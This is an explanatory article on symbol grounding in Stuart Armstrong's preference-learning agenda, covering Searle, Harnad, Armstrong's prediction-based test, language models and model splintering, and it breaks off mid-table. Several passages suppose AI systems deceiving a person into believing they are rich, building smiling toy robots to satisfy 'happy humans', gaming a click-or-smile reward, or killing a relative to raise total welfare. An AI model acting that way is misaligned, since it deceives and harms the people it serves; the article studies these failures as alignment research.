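# Symbol grounding in Stuart Armstrong's research agenda: linking human concepts to an AI's model of the world

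## What symbol grounding is, and why Armstrong's agenda needs it

Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol and what it stands for, such as the link between the word "horse" and horses, or between a pattern of activity in someone's brain and the money that person is thinking about. A symbol is any variable inside a mind, a program or a text that may stand for something else. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about where the link comes from. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the argument a practical use in 2019 with his Research Agenda v0.9, a plan for building a utility function out of one person's preferences. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Armstrong wants one that an AI could safely pursue on that person's behalf.

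One of Armstrong's examples of a preference is "I wish I was rich". To act on this wish, an AI has to find the patterns of neurons in the person's brain that represent "I" and "rich", and whatever marks the situation as wished for rather than actual. Then it has to work out what those patterns refer to in the world. "Rich" could refer to a bank balance, to freedom from work, or to doing better than the neighbours. If the AI identified the wish but misunderstood what it referred to, it might leave the person firmly convinced they were rich without making them any better off.

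### The classical problem

Most discussions start from a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980). Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand back when he receives others, and he recognises them by their shapes alone. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands none of them. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position. In his view, its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", and any meaning they appear to have is in the minds of the people who write the program and read its output.

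Searle thought his argument also held against the obvious reply of putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and motors. Suppose some of the characters entering the room come from the camera, and some of those leaving it drive the robot's arms. The man in the room knows neither fact and goes on matching shapes.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad took up the same worry and named it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it because they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world. Learning Chinese as a first language this way looks impossible, because every entry leads only to more characters and never to the things they stand for. Harnad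 added that the whole of Chinese literature would not help, since it consists of more characters. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the point for today's language software: words are symbols too, so text alone is ungrounded.

Harnad's solution is that some words must connect to the world directly, rather than through other words. A child who learns to tell horses from mules and donkeys acquires a detector for the features that horses share and the other animals lack, and the name "horse" attaches to that detector. "Stripes" is grounded in the same way. "Zebra" then takes little further learning, because it can be defined as "horse" plus "stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the detectors.

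Harnad's 1990 paper concentrates on the senses, although he calls movement equally important in a footnote. He later made action central. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, a published exchange with the chatbot, he holds that learning a category means learning what to do with its members, such as eating the edible mushrooms and leaving the poisonous ones. He estimates that about 1,000 words grounded this way are enough to define all the rest. He also denies that a language model could get its grounding in the opposite direction, by starting with words and then connecting them to things.

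*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad and Searle disagreed about a good deal, though people often treat Harnad's problem as a restatement of Searle's. Searle criticised both neural networks and programs that manipulate explicit symbols, while Harnad criticised only the symbolic programs. Harnad also thought the problem had a solution. His test for success was partly behavioural, requiring that the system be able to pick out, name and describe the things its symbols refer to.

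Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine. Armstrong instead starts with a human being, whose symbols everyone agrees already mean something, and asks how an outside observer could find out what they mean. The AI is closer to the codebreaker than to the infant with the dictionary, because it already has a world-model, an internal description that it uses to predict and plan. It can compare the person's symbols with the world as the model describes it. Harnad conceded that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model minds, and that an AI which only has to perform well can do without intrinsic meaning. Armstrong can therefore leave Searle's question open, because for his purposes it is enough that the AI reliably picks out what the person means by "rich", whether or not it understands the word.

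### From mental models to a utility function

Armstrong's agenda builds on what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference exists within a person's mental model of some small part of the world, where the person compares situations along one axis and holds the rest fixed. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gave the example of someone going to the cinema who would like a friend to come along. The model contains the film, the person, and the friend's presence or absence. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting it. "I wish I was rich" has the same form, with rich at one end of the axis and poor at the other.

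Nobody has all their preferences in mind at once, so the procedure also counts the ones a person would form if someone asked a short hypothetical question. The questions have to be short because a long one can create the preference it was supposed to uncover. The procedure weights each partial preference by its intensity. The AI then groups similar ones, extends them to situations the person never considered, and adds them up. Opposed preferences mostly end in compromise. For example, Armstrong imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games.

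People also have preferences about their preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", which raise or lower the weights of the others. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, by a sympathetic critic, describes sorting the preferences by level, combining them from the top level down, and revising the procedure after each level until it produces a utility function over whole histories of the world. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he wants a utility function because it is stable, not because he especially admires utility functions. He expects other kinds of preference to drift in directions no one controls.

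Readers tend to have strong opinions about this second half, the combining, because they can see how the pieces might fit together. Armstrong considers the first half more important because it determines what the pieces are, but it is less developed. His worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, runs the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences and aims to cover nearly all of sections 2 and 3 of the agenda, whereas symbol grounding is in section 1.

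Errors in the first half affect everything after it. In another of Armstrong's cases, someone wants to date a particular person because they believe this will bring happiness and respect. The procedure would record "being happy" and "being respected" as the real preferences, and if the belief were false, the AI would steer them away from the match. That is a bold thing to do, and it is defensible only if the AI has correctly identified what they mean by happiness and respect.

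### Why behaviour is not enough

Watching what people do would be much easier than studying their brains. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for this, infers a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) from observed behaviour. It normally assumes that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error, but human errors are often systematic. An observer therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it from their behaviour alone.

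Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The person's policy, π, is the complete list of what they do in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function, R, into a policy, and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

The opposite planner, −p, treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative: (−p)(R) = p(−R). Pairing −p with the opposite reward, −R, gives (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, the same behaviour in every situation.

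The simplest case has one choice. An employer offers someone a pay rise, and the person accepts.

| Explanation | Score for accepting | Score for declining | How the person chooses | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money, plans perfectly | +1 | −1 | Takes the highest score | Accepts |
| Hates money, plans perfectly badly | −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest score | Accepts |
| Wants nothing, follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Accepts whatever the scores | Accepts |

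Further observation cannot distinguish between these rows, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the outset that the observer knows the whole policy. This would hardly matter in physics because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, if two theories make identical predictions, either can be used to make them. But an AI that serves preferences has to act on the reward function, and it would do opposite things under the first two rows.

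When several explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to negate both parts turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so the two are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. The third row is also simple, since it just restates the behaviour and attaches a reward of zero. A mistake could be serious, because whatever an AI does, some reward function consistent with the observations makes its loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

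Armstrong and Mindermann also make a weaker claim, offered as a conjecture, that the explanation a sensible human would give is *more* complicated than the degenerate ones. They point to how much detail a sensible explanation needs. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account of the bias would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that anything simpler generates the same behaviour, since human behaviour is itself complicated. The sign-flipping argument does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite.

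People do judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. "People are not perfectly perverse" would be one. It assumes very little, and it rules out the second row of the table.

It is an open question how many such assumptions an AI would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case, in which a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for a learning system to start using psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia as information about what people want. In the bad case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too closely mixed for a few examples to separate, and the system treats a psychology paper as more behaviour to predict. Language models have since learned to discuss preferences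 and biases fluently. That looks more like the hopeful case, but a system that only predicts what people write would also discuss them fluently.

The agenda makes a normative assumption of its own, that a person's preferences are the ones in their mental models. Armstrong acknowledges that he chose this definition. It avoids the impossibility result about inferring preferences from behaviour, because mental models are facts about what happens inside the brain, and these can differ between two people who behave identically. But even a complete brain scan has no labels. Someone still has to work out which patterns amount to "rich" and what they refer to, so the definition replaces the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour with the problem of grounding symbols.

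### A grounding good enough for preferences

In section 1.2 of the agenda, Armstrong requires only that the grounding be good enough to define partial preferences, even if the traditional philosophical problem remains unsolved. He proposes to test it empirically, by checking whether a variable inside the head predicts a variable outside it. Partial preferences mostly concern ordinary life, where each symbol has what he calls a web of connotations, other symbols and concepts that vary with it. Having money, owning a large house and not worrying about the rent usually go together, so it makes little difference at first which of them "rich" strictly refers to.

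Armstrong guessed that his agenda as a whole had at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and that there was a 95% chance some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. He gave no separate estimate for symbol grounding. He saw many gaps in the implementation and no large ones in the concept, but added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same about building AI over a summer.

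Disagreement about this part of the agenda becomes easier to follow once three questions are kept apart.

Roughly, Armstrong holds that a symbol refers to the feature of the world that it reliably predicts. That might be too broad, since a thought of wealth may also predict the sight of expensive cars without referring to them.

It can be unclear how a concept applies in unfamiliar situations. An early reader of the agenda objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning was inadequate for this, and treated the difficulty as part of symbol grounding and the web of connotations. It would be similarly unclear who counts as "rich" in a society without money.

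Another reader noticed that grounding a person's symbols does not by itself connect them to the AI's way of describing the world. The AI's ontology, the basic objects and properties in its model, may not include money or persons. Finding what corresponds to them in that ontology is the problem of ontology identification. An AI could predict a person's every use of the word "rich" while its designers had no idea where to look for wealth in its world-model.

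## Armstrong's test: a symbol is grounded when it predicts a feature of the world

Armstrong published his test in 2018, the year before the agenda, in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a feature x of the world, within a given set of environments, if someone who knew X could predict x well in those environments. He called this a "derisively simple" solution to the symbol grounding problem. Unlike Harnad's solution, it does not require X to be linked to x through the senses.

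Information theory offers two ways to measure how well X predicts x. Entropy, H(x), is an observer's uncertainty about x in bits, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has 1 bit of it. Conditional entropy, H(x|X), is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows X. Mutual information is the difference between them:

I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

A good symbol has high mutual information with its feature, or low conditional entropy.

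### Why the set of environments matters

Armstrong noticed a pattern in arguments about whether a machine understands something. One side describes a situation in which the machine's variable tracks a feature of the world, and the other replies with a situation in which it doesn't. Both sides treat error as the sign of missing understanding, and an experimenter can look for error. Searle denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. In Armstrong's view, the thermostat falls short because its internal variable correlates poorly with temperature once the environment becomes at all unusual.

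Armstrong compares the thermostat with a human who badly wants to report the right temperature and may use thermometers, and with an idealised superintelligent robot with the same aim.

| Environments | Thermostat | Motivated human | Ideal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Tracks temperature | Tracks temperature | Tracks temperature |
| Ordinary life | Sometimes fails | Tracks it well | Tracks it, probably more precisely |
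| A rather dim saboteur | Fails | Mostly tracks it | Tracks it |
| A very clever saboteur | Fails | Fails | Tracks it |
| Every possible environment | Fails | Fails | Fails in some |

Outside the laboratory, someone might leave the thermostat's thermometer in the sun. A human would move it into the shade, but the thermostat just records a high temperature. If someone swapped the wire from the thermometer for another one, the reading would no longer depend on the room's temperature. It would still track the current in the wire, so Armstrong says "current" describes what the thermostat measures better than "temperature" does, although nobody could have distinguished the two in the laboratory.

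The case of the human fooled by the clever saboteur is less clear. Armstrong points out that the right information might allow the human to correct the mistake, whereas no information would help the thermostat. But he thinks that as the tricks became harder to follow, people might no longer understand temperature in those environments. He adds that someone can fail to understand x in an environment only if x is well defined there.

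### Cats, dogs and bits

Another of Armstrong's examples is a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its designers might believe they had built an animal classifier when they had really built a colour classifier.

Suppose there are 50 black cats and 50 white dogs, and the network has learned to detect colour. Before seeing the output, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an animal is a cat. The output removes all of it, so it carries 1 bit of information about "cat", and likewise 1 bit about "black". The two words are synonyms in this environment, so the question of which one the output really means has no answer.

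Now give the network 40 black cats, 10 white cats, 10 black dogs and 40 white dogs. It still gets every colour right, so its output still carries 1 bit about "black". But only 40 of the 50 animals it marks as black are cats, and 10 of the 50 it marks as white are cats too. An observer who knows the output can guess the species correctly 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

H(x|X) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

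which leaves only about 0.28 bits of information about "cat". With 25 animals of each kind it would be zero.

Mutual information ignores direction. A network that answered "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog would also carry a full bit of information about cats. The measure can therefore show that a symbol concerns wealth, but not which end of the scale is "rich". An AI that reversed the scale would respond to "I wish I was rich" by making the person poor.

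Wishes cause a further difficulty, because people mostly wish to be rich when they aren't. If the AI only recorded when the symbol "rich" was active, it might find that the symbol predicted a small bank balance. It would have to test the symbol on the person's judgements instead, such as whether they consider a particular neighbour rich, and then use the result to interpret the wish.

### The waterfall and the superintelligent thermometer

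So far, X and x have been taken as given. In *Finding the variables* (March 2019), Armstrong asked where they come from and found that correlations are far too easy to find.

A symbol can predict a feature of the world perfectly just because we defined the feature to fit it. Armstrong illustrates this with an example adapted from an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A guard looks into a greenhouse each night and forms a belief about whether there is an intruder. A nearby waterfall passes through an enormous number of distinguishable states. We could list every state the waterfall was in when the guard believed there was an intruder, and make a second list for when the guard believed there wasn't. If we define x as "the waterfall is in a state on the first list", the guard's belief predicts x perfectly, although it has nothing to do with waterfalls. They match only because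 we built x from the guard's past beliefs, much as an overfitted statistical model matches its data by memorising it. After 100 nights the two lists have 100 entries between them, but they don't help us link the guard's belief to the waterfall's state on the 101st.

The same problem arises with variables inside a person's head. A superintelligence with access to everything a person's senses took in could estimate the temperature much more accurately than the person, whose sense of heat is easily misled by a fever or by having just come in from the cold. Its estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so it counts as an internal variable. It correlates with temperature better than anything the person naturally has access to, but it isn't what the person means by "hot".

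Armstrong requires the outer variable to be a feature that is simple to define and makes sense without any knowledge of X. "There is an intruder in the greenhouse" meets both requirements. The waterfall lists meet neither, and nor does "there is an intruder, or a mannequin, or a gas that causes delusions", which would match the guard's beliefs better than the presence of real intruders does. He allows some exceptions. For example, testing someone's symbol against both "swan" and "white swan" can help show whether they think of black swans as swans.

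Simplicity is more useful here than it was for inferring preferences from behaviour, because the waterfall definition gets longer with every observation while "intruder" stays the same length. But simplicity can't help us choose between "cat" and "black", because both are short.

Armstrong wants to choose the inner variable by how people use the concept, not by how well the variable correlates with x. In a computer program, one could start with the variables the programmer named. In a person, one could look for the parts of the brain that respond to the question "are you feeling hot?" and the parts that produce the answer "yes". This would also show which end of the scale means hot. A person who had trained to estimate temperature would develop a more accurate internal variable, and it would count as theirs because they could consciously use it and write the number down. He finds unconscious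 knowledge harder to classify. Someone might have an accurate gut feeling about who is trustworthy but rarely consult it, and it is unclear whether that feeling is their concept of trustworthiness or only one input to it.

Armstrong warns that the method is for investigation and "falls apart" if anyone treats correlation as a target and adjusts X to match x, or x to match X. Adjusting X leads to the superintelligence's thermometer. Adjusting x is more dangerous for the agenda, because the feature that best matches a person's judgement that they are rich is something like "is rich, or is firmly convinced of it", which an AI could satisfy by deceiving the person.

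### Does the test assume what it should explain?

One commenter on the 2018 post objected that Armstrong had assumed an ontology, a ready-made set of objects and properties, that he wasn't entitled to given the conclusion he was working toward. Another objected to starting from variables. A child learns what a cup is by using one, long before learning the word for it. On this view, the meaning comes before the symbol, so a theory that begins with symbols and looks for their correlates skips the part that needs explaining.

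The remedies in *Finding the variables* answer some of this. They give reasons for preferring one candidate variable to another, and they don't require the internal variable to be a word or resemble one. It could be a pattern of brain activity that guides someone's hand towards a cup. But the remedies rely on an observer who already has sensible concepts, who can judge that "intruder" makes sense on its own and that the waterfall lists don't, and who knows how people use the word "hot". This would be circular as an account of where meaning comes from. Armstrong can accept a good deal of circularity, since he only needs an AI to interpret symbols that already mean something. He still can't assume that the features the AI finds simple are the ones people find simple.

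### The Linear A encyclopaedia

A later version of the theory makes the observer's role explicit. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete. It is useless to a modern reader until someone finds a short text, like the Rosetta Stone, in both Linear A and English. The whole encyclopaedia then becomes readable, even though the short text contains very little information about the world and the encyclopaedia contains exactly as many bits as before.

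The key can be short because the encyclopaedia's writer and reader both had symbols that already referred to the same world. It only has to match one set of symbols to the other. Some key might also turn a random text of the same length into truths about the world, but that key would have to contain all those truths itself. The waterfall fails for the same reason, since its key would also have to supply the content.

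Armstrong then removes "the world" from the definition. People use the concept "human being" successfully although nobody can define it unambiguously in terms of physics, so he compares one agent's symbols with another agent's. Call them A and B. B never sees A's symbol directly and works with an estimate of it, f*, which depends on what B believes about A's knowledge and ways of thinking. B regards the symbol as perfectly grounded if B has a feature of its own, f, such that for every value n and every possible history h of B's observations,

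P(f* = n | h) = P(f = n | h)

where P is the probability B assigns. In other words, B always expects A's estimate to be right. This is far too strict for real cases. If the feature is the number of people in a room, B should trust A's count when A is in the room and B is outside, but not the other way round. In practice, then, grounding another agent's symbols means working out what that agent knows, when they are likely to be mistaken, and whether they are honest. Armstrong thinks people do this all the time when they interpret each other.

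He also points out that B could consider a symbol of A's well grounded even though A has no such symbol. If A feels fear and disgust together only when cold, B might model the combination as a single symbol, "cold", and correctly predict the temperature from it. This would be harmless if B only wanted to know the temperature, but it could matter a great deal for the agenda, because partial preferences exist in the person's own mental models. An AI might credit someone with preferences about a concept they don't have.

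### The forecast about language models

Armstrong applied this framework to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had learned to continue text by predicting the next word. He suspected that it and its successors, which he called GPT-n, would not reach superhuman capability, because their symbols were "almost certainly ungrounded".

He compared two models a system could use to write like a human, a full physical model of humanity and its surroundings and a simplified model of how people produce text. GPT-3 was plainly not modelling people from electrons upwards. As long as the simplified model worked, nothing would push the system towards the physical one, and small improvements were very unlikely to lead there even if the physical model were much better. GPT-n would therefore level off near the best current human ability. To test this, he proposed training such a system on all the physics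 papers written up to 1904, perhaps leaving out those of Hendrik Lorentz, who had anticipated parts of relativity, and seeing whether it produced special and general relativity. He would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did.

The comparison leaves out many intermediate cases. People don't model each other from electrons upwards either, and Armstrong counts their symbols as grounded. A language model could have variables that track horses, rent and weather at about the level of detail people use, and by the 2018 definition those variables would be symbols for those things. His encyclopaedia also suggests that a model might learn such variables from text. Grounded writers produced the text, and he notes in the same essay that the way words occur together is evidence of what they refer to.

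In 2021 Armstrong offered a trick prompt as evidence for his view. It was a list of instructions telling whoever continued the text to identify themselves, avoid lists, spell out numbers and write sentences of at least 20 words. The list broke off partway through an item. GPT-3 continued with a list of short facts about a children's novel, with dates in figures. Armstrong thought most people would have understood the instructions easily. A commenter replied that there was no right completion, because the text stopped before the instructions ended and the rules contradicted one another. The commenter added that most people fail a similar classroom trick, in which the last line of a long worksheet tells them to ignore the rest and just write their name. Nobody had tried Armstrong's prompt on people, so it is weak evidence either way.

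Armstrong and two collaborators later ran a cleaner test. They gave GPT-3 a diary-like text about a woman going to work each day and repeated before every line that she had died on Friday. GPT-3 continued the text with her going to the office on Saturday with a probability of over 99.7%. When they mentioned the death only once, this probability fell to about 43%, and about 34% of the time the text continued with someone finding her dead. Armstrong concluded that GPT-3 had a small amount of understanding. His definition was designed to allow for such partial understanding, and here the link between "died" and its consequences held in only some environments.

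### Models trained on historical text

Several groups have now built models that resemble the one in Armstrong's physics proposal. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and described to it observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the model once suggested, when asked about the photoelectric effect, that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books. Hla had also given it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, an important step towards general relativity, so even a success there would have been partly due to the prompt.

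The failure is little evidence about grounding, because the model is weak. It has about 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested it on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It answered 36.7% of the easier set and 23.9% of the harder set correctly, where guessing would get about 25%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on modern text with half as many parameters, scored 50.8% and 28.2%. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar modern wording, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge for historical models in general, but nobody would expect a model at this level to discover relativity even if its symbols were grounded.

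A companion model of the same size, *GPT-1905*, comes closer to Armstrong's date. Its training text ends just before Einstein's papers of 1905 and includes Lorentz's electron theory, which Armstrong had thought of removing. The largest model of this kind in April 2026 had 13 billion parameters and used text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that it could write very simple computer programs after seeing a few examples, although it knew nothing of digital computers. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. They consider this a hint that it understood inverse functions, but say much progress is still needed.

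Success would also be hard to interpret, because later text gets into the training data. The same model could name the president of the United States in 1936 and describe his legislation. If a historical model produced relativity, researchers would first have to rule out that the theory was in its training data.

### What the mathematics of 2026 tested

Armstrong's forecast has failed, at least in mathematics, where AI has risen well above the plateau he expected. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on it for nearly 80 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids,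 which roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented proofs of the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard assumption about how hard certain computations are), and existence results in quantum field theory. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, notes that software can check the proof but human experts have yet to understand it.

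None of this refutes his definition, because the forecast also relied on two further claims, that GPT-n's symbols were ungrounded and that a system with ungrounded symbols could not go far beyond its human sources. At least one of those claims was wrong, but we can't determine which from the proofs alone. The proofs also provide little evidence about whether a model's variable for "rich" tracks wealth, since the features that matter in a proof are mathematical.

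Armstrong listed reinforcement learning and human ranking of outputs among the pressures that could push a system towards a better model of the world. Developers have since used both heavily, rewarding models for answers that pass a check or that people prefer, so today's systems are no longer the pure text predictors of his argument. He doubted that gradual improvement under such pressure would lead anywhere, which was probably too pessimistic. *The Vector Grounding Problem* goes further and argues that reinforcement learning can ground a language model's words because it adds causal contact with people and the world.

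In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) separates an engineering problem of grounding, which shows up as faults in performance, from a philosophical one, which people raise even when performance is flawless. He denies that the philosophical problem applies to language models. Armstrong's test addresses the engineering problem, so better performance is evidence of grounding under his test, though it never could be for Searle.

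*LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the best current case for something like Armstrong's original worry. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that language models could prove theorems from Einstein's premises but argues that they could not have come up with the premises, because there was too little data to generalise from and the step depended on sensory experience. Mathematical proofs are mostly the kind of work he grants that models could do. But the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 cites, saw a real conceptual advance in the unit distance result, with small new abstractions and no brute-force search, though he thought it still combined ideas already in the literature. Humphries describes a newer model that forms its own hypotheses about open questions in history, which makes it hard to defend the claim that models are generally unable to invent explanations.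 Whether they could discover new physics from sparse evidence remains a separate question.

Mullainathan and his colleagues have some evidence on this from a smaller system, a model of orbital mechanics. In July 2026 they gave it several simulated solar systems, all obeying Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravitation. It came up with a different wrong law for each solar system. By Armstrong's standard, whatever the model had in place of gravity was at best a symbol for the pull within one solar system, and widening the set of environments to two was enough to show this.

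## The web of connotations: carrying a concept into unfamiliar situations

Human concepts also work in some environments and fail in others. Football players can tell whether an ordinary game counts as football, but the rules don't cover players who have jetpacks and can clone themselves. Armstrong used this example in 2018 to argue that a concept can be clear in ordinary life even if it has no good general definition. People learn most concepts from examples, and they pick up each concept's web of connotations in the process. For example, a good person is usually also loyal, considerate, kind and truthful. People don't list these properties when they call someone good, and Armstrong thinks a philosopher investigating goodness would have to start by identifying them.

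### When two meanings can count as one

The web often lets an AI avoid choosing between possible meanings. Armstrong explains this with a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" on seeing a rabbit. Quine argued that the linguist could never be sure whether the word meant "rabbit", "food", "undetached rabbit-part", or even "there will be a storm tonight", if the speaker takes rabbits for omens.

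Armstrong treats the meaning of "gavagai" as a question about prediction. After enough observations, we can tell whether G, the pattern in the speaker's brain that goes with the word, predicts rabbits or storms better. Observation can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit-parts, because the parts are present whenever a rabbit is. If nothing in the speaker's normal experience separates the two, Armstrong counts them as synonyms and G as a symbol for both. An experimenter might invent a situation that did separate them, but it would be unclear whether the speaker's answer showed what "gavagai" had meant all along or extended the word to a new case.

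This is a good enough answer for most partial preferences. Someone who likes having rabbits in the garden will be happy with the same gardens under either translation. But a powerful AI can create situations where the translations differ. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* gives the example of an AI that has to make humans happy, with humans defined as featherless bipeds with flat nails and happiness as smiling with high levels of certain hormones. These definitions work fairly well for the things that exist now, but they also fit tiny toy robots with painted smiles and some hormones around their processors, which nobody has had a reason to build.

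One commenter suggested defining categories by ancestry, since no AI can change the past. By this definition, penguins are birds because they descend from birds. Another replied that requiring happy humans to come causally from humans wouldn't rule out molecular smiley faces modelled on human faces.

### Narrow and broad extensions

Armstrong describes two ways to extend the concept of "good" to new situations. A narrow extension keeps only what seems to be the core of the concept. For example, someone might follow the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that a victim's distance makes no moral difference, and reduce goodness to increasing total welfare. Armstrong calls this "EAGood", after the effective altruism movement. A broad extension, which he calls "MundaneGood", involves spelling out the concept's connotations, such as loyalty, kindness and truthfulness, then combining them and extending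 the combination.

Most people who are good in one sense are also good in the other, but this might not be true of an AI. Armstrong imagines leaving an ageing relative in an AI's care. A MundaneGood AI would do its best for the relative, because a good human in that role would. An EAGood AI would help only if this increased total welfare, and it might kill the relative quickly if the rest of humanity gained enough from the death.

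The broad extension is much harder to write down, but it keeps people's expectations of a good person a decent guide to what the AI will do, even where those expectations depend on properties nobody thought to specify. The properties can conflict, though, and someone would still have to decide which matters more. A loyal friend and a truthful one might give the police different answers, and unfamiliar situations could produce many more such conflicts.

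A commenter thought Armstrong's approach to definitions favoured the human point of view, since a mobile phone might make an excellent chair for a two-legged creature the size of a hamster. Armstrong replied that this was deliberate, because he was trying to work out what humans value.

### What the agenda does when a concept breaks down

Some concepts can't be extended satisfactorily to all situations. An oak tree is natural and an aircraft carrier isn't, but it's less clear whether the word applies to English landscapes that people have shaped for centuries, or to a cow that could be produced by either selective breeding or genetic engineering. In the agenda, Armstrong proposes replacing a preference for natural products with preferences for some of the word's connotations, such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", which extend better. Whether this satisfies the person depends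 on why they cared. Someone who opposes artificial genetic modification might accept the selectively bred cow if they object only to the technique, but not if they distrust that kind of interference in general.

Armstrong also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. People can say what they would want if plants were conscious, but a conscious plant might not be a plant as they understand the word. He suggests treating ambiguous extreme situations as slightly bad in themselves, so that the AI avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. This is sensible as long as the AI can keep the world fairly close to ordinary life. If an extreme situation arises anyway, people's preferences about it will have little influence, even though the AI has the most freedom in such situations.

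### The objection about conscious experience

An early reader raised the most serious objection, which concerns recognising positive experiences in an arbitrary physical system. The reader proposed studying what people do when they "do philosophy" and teaching that to an AI.

Armstrong replied that this is a matter for symbol grounding and the web, but that mostly moves the problem without solving it. In people, positive experiences go with smiles, cheerful reports, certain brain chemicals, a living body and a continuing identity. The web gives an AI a reason to consider all of these, but an arbitrary physical system may have some and lack others. Armstrong later discussed two examples, a program that prints "I am happy" forever and people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. His instinct was to count the people as capable of happiness and to put the program in a separate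 category, but he regarded these as judgement calls. These judgements matter because an AI that excluded the people with amnesia would be free to sacrifice their happiness to other goals.

Armstrong's predictive test can't settle the harder cases either. An experimenter can check a cat classifier by looking at the animal, but nobody can independently check whether a strange system is having an experience. His later suggestions are closer to the reader's. The AI would use people's preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be consistent, to choose between extensions of a concept, and would act on a cautious mixture of those that remained. This is useful for deciding how to act while the question is open, but it doesn't determine which systems have experiences.

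### Model splintering, step by step

In 2020 Armstrong named the general problem "model splintering". It occurs when an AI's model of the world changes and features that used to occur together no longer do, so a goal defined by those features becomes ambiguous. He illustrates this with an AI whose job is to make people happy.

The AI talks to people one at a time, and afterwards each person clicks either "happy" or "disappointed". The designers give it a reward of 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. The AI then learns to detect smiles and finds that, in its training data, people who smile nearly always click "happy". Its reward could now be about clicks or smiles, but this makes no practical difference, since pursuing either produces both. Later it meets people who smile and leave without filling in the survey, and bored people who click at random. The reward itself has now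 splintered, because pursuing clicks and pursuing smiles require different actions.

Armstrong proposes a measure of how serious this is:

gap = Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r)

Here r is a candidate reward and f(r) is its weight, which is higher for simple candidates that match the training labels. The function m gives the highest expected score the AI could reach by pursuing a reward. The first term lets the AI pursue each candidate separately, while the second makes it find one policy for the weighted mixture. Suppose there are two candidates with a weight of ½ each, and three policies with these invented scores:

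| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Mixture |
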